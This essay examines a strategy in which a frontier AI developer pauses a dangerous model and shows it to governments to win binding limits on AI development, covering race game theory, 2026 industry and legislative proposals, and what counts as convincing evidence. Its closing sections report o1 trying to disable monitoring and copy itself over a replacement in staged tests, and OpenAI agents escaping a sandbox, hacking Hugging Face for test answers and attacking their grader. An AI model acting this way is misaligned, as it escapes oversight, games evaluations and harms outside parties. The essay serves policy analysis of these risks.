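# Using a paused frontier AI model to persuade governments to slow AI development

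## What the plan is and what it depends on

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Sometimes one of them finds that an unreleased model can do something that could cause mass harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company can withhold that model and pause work on stronger ones. During the pause, it can show government officials what the model does and ask them for limits on AI development that bind its competitors as well as itself. Supporters hope this will turn one company's caution into a rule for everyone. Critics doubt that officials would believe the company or respond by slowing AI development.

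The companies in question are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which train models at or near the highest capability that exists. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for how such companies might stop together, counts a model as frontier if it comes close to or exceeds the average of the most capable existing models, and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition matters here because a model that differs from all earlier models may have abilities that nobody has looked for yet.

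Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they depend on the developer for access to an unreleased one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It depended on those companies for access to their best internal models and for unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them. A developer that withholds a dangerous model therefore has evidence that governments, rivals and the public lack, and it decides who sees that evidence. This advantage gives the plan its force, but it also gives officials a reason to be suspicious, because the same developer is asking for the rule.

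### The lead and the pause

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its best model. This is hard to measure. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between models anyone can download and closed models by almost a factor of two. A rival may also have an unreleased model, in which case the leader could be well ahead of every model on sale but only slightly ahead of that rival.

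A pause is a developer's decision to stop training, releasing or internally using more capable models for a time. Each of these has different effects. A company that stops releasing models gives up revenue, but its engineers can still use the new model to build the next one, so its lead in capability may even grow. Models already help substantially with this work: Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Limiting internal use takes that help away. Stopping training prevents the next model from being built and reduces the developer's lead most directly. Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back publication of related research.

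Anthropic has tried two of these at once. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would limit its internal use of a new frontier model by waiting 14 days before using it to improve future AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He also said the company was delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

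A leading developer that stops training entirely loses roughly a month of its lead for every month it stops, because its rivals keep working. Slowing down loses less of the lead. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts half its computing power into capability research gets through this period in 18 months. One that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months, only 4.1 months longer, because its stock of chips keeps growing and it reaches each later stage with more of them. Still, 4.1 months may be more than the whole lead. In the fictional scenario *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, Anthropic has a two-month lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation per day while it holds back. Under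 the company's scaling policy, as the scenario describes it, the delay ends when Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when the lead is gone.

The danger also doesn't go away during a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), treats risk as depending on how far the most capable AI model is ahead of safety knowledge, so a model that already exists keeps generating risk until safety research catches up with it.

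The plan also requires a company to reach the frontier before it pauses, because only then does it have a model worth showing to anyone, and getting there pushes its competitors to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a leading company can do more to pull its competitors towards better practice, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A critic can reply that the plan relies on evidence produced by the same race it is meant to slow.

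### Why a developer would want its rivals bound

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless from what it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports another justification for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This matters for the plan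 too, because a developer may look less hard for dangers if it expects to suffer for finding them.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, gives a simple version with two countries, and the arithmetic is the same for two companies. Each chooses to pace (develop at a moderate speed) or to race. Whoever reaches AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower player's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25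 and c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Developer 1's first in each cell.

| | Developer 2 paces | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 paces | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Developer 2 paces, Developer 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by pacing. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. Developer 1 does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for Developer 2, so both race and get 5 each when they could have had 6 by pacing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of racing, attributes the same ranking to people who favour racing. They prefer racing alone, followed by mutual restraint, a mutual race and, last, holding back alone.

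A government can change these numbers by fining developers that race. If the fine is more than 2, pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer that would never pace alone could sensibly ask for such a fine, even though the fine would apply to it too.

Not everyone accepts that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, it is one only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the gain from racing against a cautious rival exceeds the added risk. If c rises from 1 to 3 in the example, racing against a cautious rival yields 5, less than the 6 from pacing. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, since a player who expects the other to race still does better by racing (3 against 1). This is a stag hunt, a game in which everyone wants to cooperate provided that the others do. A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*,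 argues that the real race is a stag hunt. It compares the harm from losing control of a superintelligent AI with the value of winning the race. If the harm is nine times as large as the value of winning, building when the other side doesn't has a negative expected value once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent (at exactly 10 percent, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 percent.

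Fudenberg and Koh reach a compatible result with two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, they can sustain a slower pace without government involvement: the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both patterns are possible. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

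The disagreement affects what the plan has to achieve. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, information alone won't stop it and somebody has to impose penalties. If it is a stag hunt, or could become one once people appreciate the risk, then showing the danger convincingly achieves part of what is needed, and the rest is assuring each party that the others are holding back. Abraham and colleagues point out that in every version of their game, a player who expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. So verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping to agreed limits, is needed on either view.

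Alaga and Schuett considered whether developers could agree among themselves to hold back products, and named antitrust law as a main obstacle because such an agreement between competitors can look like a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

The plan aims for a wider slowdown, meaning limits on the pace of AI development that also bind the leader's rivals, at home or abroad. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the cautious speed, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 75 percent with three developers racing and 4.1 percent under a common rule. Gan borrows the 75 percent from a worked example and treats it as the top of a range, so the direction of the difference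 is more reliable than its size, which deserves little trust. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, isn't a wider slowdown by this definition, because it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. The pauses that companies chose for themselves in 2026 don't qualify either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

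### Briefing, disclosure and lobbying

A developer can bring its case to a government privately, publicly, or both. In a private briefing, it gives officials evidence about a particular model, which may include details that would help an attacker if leaked, but few people can check its claims. Publicly disclosing some or all of the evidence lets independent experts examine it and voters react to it, but also shows rivals and foreign governments what is now possible. OpenAI made such a disclosure on July 21, 2026, when it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Companies often combine the two approaches. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages redacted, and says it will share with policymakers its findings on the most worrying routes to novel biological and chemical weapons.

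Lobbying means asking for a rule. It needs no new evidence and can happen in private or in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lobbied in this sense when he talked with White House officials about the need to slow development. So did the more than 1,200 AI company employees who, by Axios' count, signed a 2026 petition asking the US government to back an international effort at pacing. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development, without necessarily stopping it. The plan combines lobbying with a briefing, a disclosure or both. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that could find and exploit software flaws, mainly provided evidence, even if requests accompanied or followed it.

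### The five links

For the plan to work, five things have to happen, each building on the ones before:

1. The developer shows that its model is dangerous. This fails if the test is ambiguous, or if the most telling details are too sensitive to show.
2. Officials believe what they see. They may instead take it for marketing, or for an attempt to shut out competitors.
3. Officials decide to limit development and not to exploit the capability. This fails if they want the model for their own armed forces or spies, or conclude that their country has to get further ahead.
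4. They act before the lead runs out. This fails if a rival matches the model while the rule is still a draft.
5. Other countries join. They may refuse because they can't verify the limits, or because they would rather catch up while the leader stands still.

The plan needs all five conditions to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about one time in three. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A more careful demonstration is more likely to convince governments, but it takes longer and so uses up more of the developer's lead over its competitors.

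Worse, showing that a model is dangerous often also shows that it is valuable, since a model that can break into a hospital's computers can break into an enemy's. In terms of the RAND model, the briefing is supposed to raise c, the perceived cost of racing, but it may also raise A, the perceived prize. In the earlier example, raising c from 1 to 3 would on its own turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But if the briefing also raises A from 10 to 18, the gain from racing against a cautious rival becomes 0.25 × 16 = 4. This is more than c, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, with more at stake than before.

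The plan can still do some good without all five links. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, argues that the US government could, with almost no preparation, make American companies slow down. It argues that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If that is right, a domestic limit is worth having even while other countries stay out, though its value depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

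## Who has proposed it and what they would ask for

Researchers worked out versions of this plan years before any company had a model alarming enough to try it with. They wrote mostly about what a cautious developer should show, to whom, and what it could hope to gain. The requests that companies, employees and lawmakers made in 2026 are about limits on AI development, and some would restrict it very little.

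### Proposals from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described an imaginary company called Magma that believes it can build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma has between six months and two years before a competitor is likely to deploy something comparable. Karnofsky also imagined an International AI Agency (IAIA) that tracks the most advanced projects and tries to stop the dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. He expected its influence to come mainly from its reputation for good judgment, though he also suggested that Congress might authorise the executive branch in advance to act on its formal recommendations.

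One task Karnofsky gave cautious developers was threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and showing others the results. He doubted that watching models in ordinary use would reveal the worst dangers. Developers might have to examine a model's internal workings, build other models to audit it, or deliberately train a model to behave badly in some limited way so that people could see the pattern. The work begins before anybody can deploy transformative AI safely, and its audience is anyone who might otherwise rush, including rival companies and governments. Evidence of high danger could persuade many of them to slow down, while evidence of low danger would let cautious developers go ahead with fewer painful trade-offs. Later versions of the idea tend to leave out the possibility that the danger is low, which is a loss because officials have more reason to believe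 an alarming result from a company that would also have published a reassuring one.

Magma tries to stay ahead of less careful developers, strike deals with more careful ones and deploy safe systems that help defend against unsafe ones, rather than building its strategy around a pause. Magma or the IAIA would ask governments to suppress dangerous AI around the world only if those measures seemed likely to fail. Karnofsky thought that whoever made the request should already know the governments well, because a badly handled warning might convince them to deploy the most advanced AI they could before their rivals did. He also wanted developers to be selective about what they shared, since evidence of the size of the risk also shows how powerful AI is becoming. He assumed that the company and the agency both mean well and see each other as well-meaning, which removes much of the difficulty that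 a real company would have with a real government.

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend), included the idea in his 2024 checklist of what the company would have to get right, under "smoking gun" demonstrations of emerging risks. He proposed that when a danger that researchers have only theorised about begins to appear in real models, Anthropic should turn the evidence into something simple enough for policymakers to follow. This would happen before transformative AI, and it would test the company's own beliefs about the risk as well as inform the government. Bowman expected governments to be so heavily involved by the time models are broadly superhuman that Anthropic would no longer have to make the biggest decisions alone.

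Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that this didn't say what should happen once officials took charge. They would probably ask people at the companies what to do, so the companies needed an answer ready. He proposed delaying wildly superhuman AI for perhaps five years or more after transformative AI arrives. Demonstrations would help by making governments willing to give up more for restraint, and he wanted them to cover the capabilities that most worry national security officials as well as speculative risks. He also wanted to reduce how much governments would have to give up. Huge amounts of AI labour could go into better satellite tracking of data centres, better ways of verifying an agreement, rewards for those who join it and penalties for those who don't.

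On this view, a developer can use the dangerous model both as evidence for governments and to do some of the research that would make a slowdown enforceable. A company that stops releasing or training models can still use its best one to work on verification, but a company that stops using the model internally loses the research help Greenblatt was counting on. His reply also called for much stronger security. He thought that a model able to multiply the speed of AI research needs protection against the most capable states, and that Bowman's checklist put off that level of protection for too long. A developer that briefs governments about such a model before securing it reveals that it has something worth stealing.

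Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, published a plan in January 2025 that borrows the name Magma and is more specific about timing. Magma should prepare while scaling up its models about as fast as it can, until AI makes its software research roughly three times faster. Clymer argued that scaling does little harm before that point, so slowing down would gain little. He thought Magma should probably slow down substantially some time after it, but found the exact moment hard to specify. The easiest improvement he saw was for a developer to state plainly what the extreme risks are, how ready it is for them and what would have to be done, which no AI company seemed to be doing. He emphasised candour more than staged displays, and he preferred a long coordinated pause to handing research over to trustworthy AI systems.

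If neither is possible, Clymer's last option is for Magma to slow down alone and let others overtake it, which he called self-destruction. Even that could help persuade others, because a company that didn't believe its own warning would have too much to lose by giving up first place. But the companies with the least to lose by dropping out also have the smallest audience. Clymer thought that a developer among the leaders might gain a lot by staying in the race, and that the case for leaving is better for one that is lagging. But one reader of his plan guessed that there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the important players would listen if the leader shut down, called on the others to stop and showed them why. The reader expected them to ignore a company further back.

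Greenblatt later sorted the possible strategies by how much political will exists and how much time it provides. In Plan A, there is enough will for an international agreement, in practice a deal between the United States and China, that allows about ten years of slower progress. In Plan B, the US government makes a longer American lead one of its top security priorities, which gives developers one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, there is no serious government help, and the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, the leading company isn't willing to do even that, and only ten to thirty employees who take the risk seriously do the work.

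A developer that shows officials its paused model is trying to move from Plan C to Plan B or Plan A. If the 15 percent guess were right and success gained two years, the middle of the range for Plan B, the attempt would gain an expected 3.6 months (0.15 × 24), as much as some developers' entire lead. The 15 percent is one person's guess, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the briefing backfires, but it helps explain why someone might try the plan while expecting it to fail. Plan B doesn't require officials to worry about loss of control. They could want a longer lead purely because they fear foreign hackers with a similar model, so a demonstration of hacking might get a developer to Plan B even if a demonstration of misbehaviour would not.

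### Requests to the industry and to governments in 2026

Anthropic made its first request of that summer on June 4, when it published a post by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, and Marina Favaro about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Clark and Favaro argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, and they wanted that option to be verifiable and coordinated across companies and countries. In the last of the futures they describe, AI runs the whole research process, people only oversee it, and the supply of computing power largely determines its speed. They didn't say that this had happened. According to *The Capitalist's Conscience*, a commentary on the post, they reasoned that institutions that wait for proof will be obsolete by the time it arrives.

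A blogger was skeptical of this in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), recalling that the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that now looks dated. The blogger added that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue.

The employees' petition of July 28, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", made a similar request to the United States government. It asked the government to "support an international effort" that would produce "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that the number later passed 1,300, with signatories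 at every US frontier company. They also note that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted in support.

Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this might reflect the political moment, since the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few clear rules. The vagueness also made the letter easy to sign. It calls for the means to carry out a wider slowdown but not yet for the slowdown itself, so people who want to slow down today and people who only want to be able to slow down later can both agree with it.

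OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits for the whole industry, which went further than the blueprint for federal law that the company had published on June 2. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that it would give its evaluator no power to block a model's deployment. An official who heard both proposals could reasonably have wondered which one to take seriously.

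*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on September 3 by Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, calls for the leading developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The lawmakers, who sponsored what they describe as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, cited AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. The agreement would last until safety research catches up with the models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*. This standard is demanding because it ties the end of the slowdown to the state of the science, and someone would have to judge when safety research has caught up. The proposal also depends on competitors agreeing to hold back, which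 antitrust law makes risky.

In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the government would impose the domestic slowdown. That removes the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other. But it requires much more of officials, who would have to be persuaded before any slowdown could begin.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

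Amodei made the most detailed requests, and they changed considerably between June and November. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that it was time to go beyond transparency laws. Anthropic had supported such laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might miss the important ones. He now thought Claude Mythos Preview had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. This argument clearly follows the plan's logic, since it uses an actual model as evidence for changing the law.

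The law he had in mind resembles aviation safety regulation. A qualified third party would test each powerful model, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that failed. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. He left room for harsher measures if models come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, but thought it too early to write them. The proposal would not limit how quickly a developer could release models that passed.

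By September Amodei also wanted a limit on speed, and he gave two reasons in his first essay on pacing. The first was that AI had begun to build its successors, so progress had sped up drastically since about the start of the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped its test environment, attacked targets unrelated to its task, including the AI firm Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded its work. This incident did the most to strengthen his request, and it was an accident at a competitor, not a demonstration arranged to persuade anyone. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

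Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that even if Amodei is sincere, his company is winning the race, and it is far from obvious that the industry should police itself.

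In October Politico obtained a more modest proposal, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it contained the proposals the company had been advocating since June. The threshold for blocking a model attracted the most attention. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives it as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

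Then, on November 30, Amodei published an outline of a much stronger law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and thresholds for pacing in general. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only before release (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is 14 days, and it came with a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

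| Request | What it would limit | Who decides | What triggers the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Deployment of models above a threshold of computing power | The government, in light of a third party's assessment | Unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, or from automated research that speeds these up |
| October draft bill | Release or use of a model | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls |
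| November principles | Release, internal training, and early use of a new model to improve its successors | The government or licensed third parties for testing | Test results, capability gains without matching gains in safety and security, or (for the waiting period) a significantly more capable model |

The October draft's requirement that a risk be "imminent" would make it less useful to a developer that has paused. Suppose such a developer shows officials an unreleased model that can break into hospital computers, and tells them a competitor will have an equivalent in four months. The developer is holding its own model back, so that model poses little imminent risk, and the competitor's model doesn't exist yet. On a natural reading of the threshold, the Commerce Department would have to wait until the competitor had nearly finished, and by then the developer's lead would be gone. A law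 like this could stop a particular model at the last moment, but it wouldn't do much to slow the field.

Stopping a model would be difficult even at the last moment under the draft bill described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a court, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

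The evaluators were another weak point. They would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But the evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill with standards and licensing requirements for evaluators that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

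The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set its own safety standards, so stricter standards would require another act of Congress. Hashim therefore concludes that the bill arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. But he says its provisions on company security are good, and that it handles containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

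A serious argument for a high threshold is that officials who can stop any model they call dangerous can also punish a company they dislike. Amodei had asked in June for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Hashim traces the draft to this fear, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But the plan needs officials with enough power to restrain every developer, and a company that distrusts those officials will be tempted to define that power so narrowly that they can't use it.

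Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He defended the rest as a translation of the June proposals for a few congressional offices. He said it left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company circulates what it is asking for, not its ideal law. But he objected that a draft serves as a template and an anchor, so lawmakers had learned what compromise Anthropic would settle for. This is a problem for a developer trying to persuade officials that the danger is extreme, because they may take a mild bill as a sign that the danger is mild.

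The November outline addresses several of these complaints. It restores the power to block releases and extends it to internal training, where a wider slowdown would have to take effect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei now says a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state laws, with states free to go further in most areas.

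Critics could still call the waiting period weak. If each new model must wait 90 days before helping to build the next, models can improve their successors at most about four times a year. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds of improvement a year, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. Training time would lower all of these numbers. A developer that releases a much better model twice a year would stay within the legal limit, although each new model would start contributing two or three months late. Older models that had completed their wait could continue doing research in the meantime. The rule would tightly constrain developers only if self-improvement became much faster than that, which Amodei says he wants to prevent. The wait would also end on a fixed date whether or not anyone had learned to make the model safe, whereas the state lawmakers' agreement would continue until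 safety research had caught up.

The fifth part of the outline could be much stricter, because it would block the training or deployment of any model whose capabilities had grown without matching gains in safety and security. Its strictness would depend on where the thresholds were set, and Amodei calls the whole outline an early one. He considers a full halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

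## What a convincing demonstration consists of

An official who hears that an unreleased model is dangerous will want to know what it did, how often it does it, whether someone could have done the same without it, and whether it would happen outside a test. A developer can offer four kinds of evidence, but none answers all of these questions.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
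| Live display of a capability | The model can do this at least once | How often it succeeds, and how much harder the task is without it |
| Controlled trial with novices | How much the model helped these people with these tasks | Whether a newer model or more practised users would do better |
| Record of misbehaviour in tests | The model behaves badly under the test's conditions | Why it did so, and whether it would in ordinary use |
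| Real incident | The behaviour can harm people or companies outside a test | Whether to blame the model or poor security, and whether it will happen again |

The plan depends on officials acting before a disaster, so they have to give some weight to evidence other than past harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argued that they should, and its examples of such evidence included simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The report also noted that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, which leaves a lot of room for argument about what any one test means.

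### Hacking and biological weapons

Hacking suits a live demonstration because a software flaw either exists or doesn't. The developer can run the attack on an isolated copy of a program while the government's own experts watch, and the experts can choose the program so that nobody suspects a rehearsal. They don't have to trust the developer or understand how the model works, because they can see whether the model got in, and the people who maintain the program can confirm the flaw. Fixing the flaw doesn't spoil the evidence, since the model can find another one. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Claude Mythos's hacking ability with changing the administration's position on safety testing. Such a demonstration is still weak evidence of how the model would perform against a live network with people defending it.

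Biological weapons are much harder to demonstrate, because nobody can responsibly build one to prove that the instructions work. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, came about as close as anyone could. In April 2023 he carried a small black box into a secure building beside the White House, according to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

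The box proved that a chatbot would provide such information and that a specialist could collect the ingredients. It didn't prove that he had needed the chatbot, or that someone without his training could have told a good recipe from a bad one or done the laboratory work. Researchers measure how much a model helps by its uplift, which is the chance of success with the model minus the chance of success with the best alternative, usually an internet search. If 30 percent of novices succeed with a model and 28 percent succeed with a search engine, the uplift is only two percentage points.

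Casagrande's written account of the research was more careful than the box. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with AI developers since that February, after Anthropic approached it. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that his team had written several dozen questions covering every stage of making a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times, because a model's answers can vary. The models answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes. The team then repeated more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated earlier models, and those versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk.

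The statement also described a small trial that the research organisation RAND had run with Gryphon. Several teams with similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. The teams with the model planned the operational side significantly better, but the scientific side of their plans wasn't significantly different. Casagrande suggested that the models might still make too many mistakes, or that the researchers might not have known how to use them effectively. He called the result preliminary because there were few teams, and said nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to settle the question.

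*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory and some of them, chosen at random, had help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This result might reasonably make an official who remembered the black box feel misled. But the trial measured whether people could do the work, and a chatbot can give accurate instructions to someone who can't carry them out.

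The trial doesn't prove that the models were harmless, though. If the novices had been split evenly and a fifth of those without AI had succeeded, a trial of that size would have missed a real increase to 30 percent with AI help about seven times in ten. The trial also didn't directly test trained biologists or models released since. A developer that has paused with a newer model can fairly point out that Hong and colleagues didn't test it, but the developer then needs a trial of its own. A developer with a two-month lead would struggle to recruit the novices in that time, let alone finish the laboratory work.

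### Loss of control

Evidence that a model might escape its developer's control usually comes from staged tests. In 2024 OpenAI published results from such tests on its o1 model, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 system card*. When testers led o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to deactivate the monitoring 5 percent of the time. When it found memos in which its supposed developers planned to replace it, it tried to copy itself over the new model in 2 percent of cases.

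The obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the memos and built a situation in which an escape made sense, so the model may have continued the story much as it would continue a thriller. The tests can still teach us something, as staged car crashes teach engineers. But engineers know how a staged crash compares with a real one, and nobody knows how a model's behaviour in a staged test compares with its behaviour in a real situation.

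A responsible developer also destroys evidence of misbehaviour when it corrects the model. If a model tries to disable its monitoring, the developer will train it until it stops, and officials who visit a month later will see a well-behaved model. They can't tell by watching it whether the training removed the tendency or only taught the model to behave in situations that resemble the test. Demonstrations of hacking don't have this problem, because the repair changes the software and leaves the model's ability alone. A developer that wants to persuade anyone of misbehaviour should therefore keep a secure copy of the model from before the corrective training, along with full records of what it did.

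Nobody staged the escape of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

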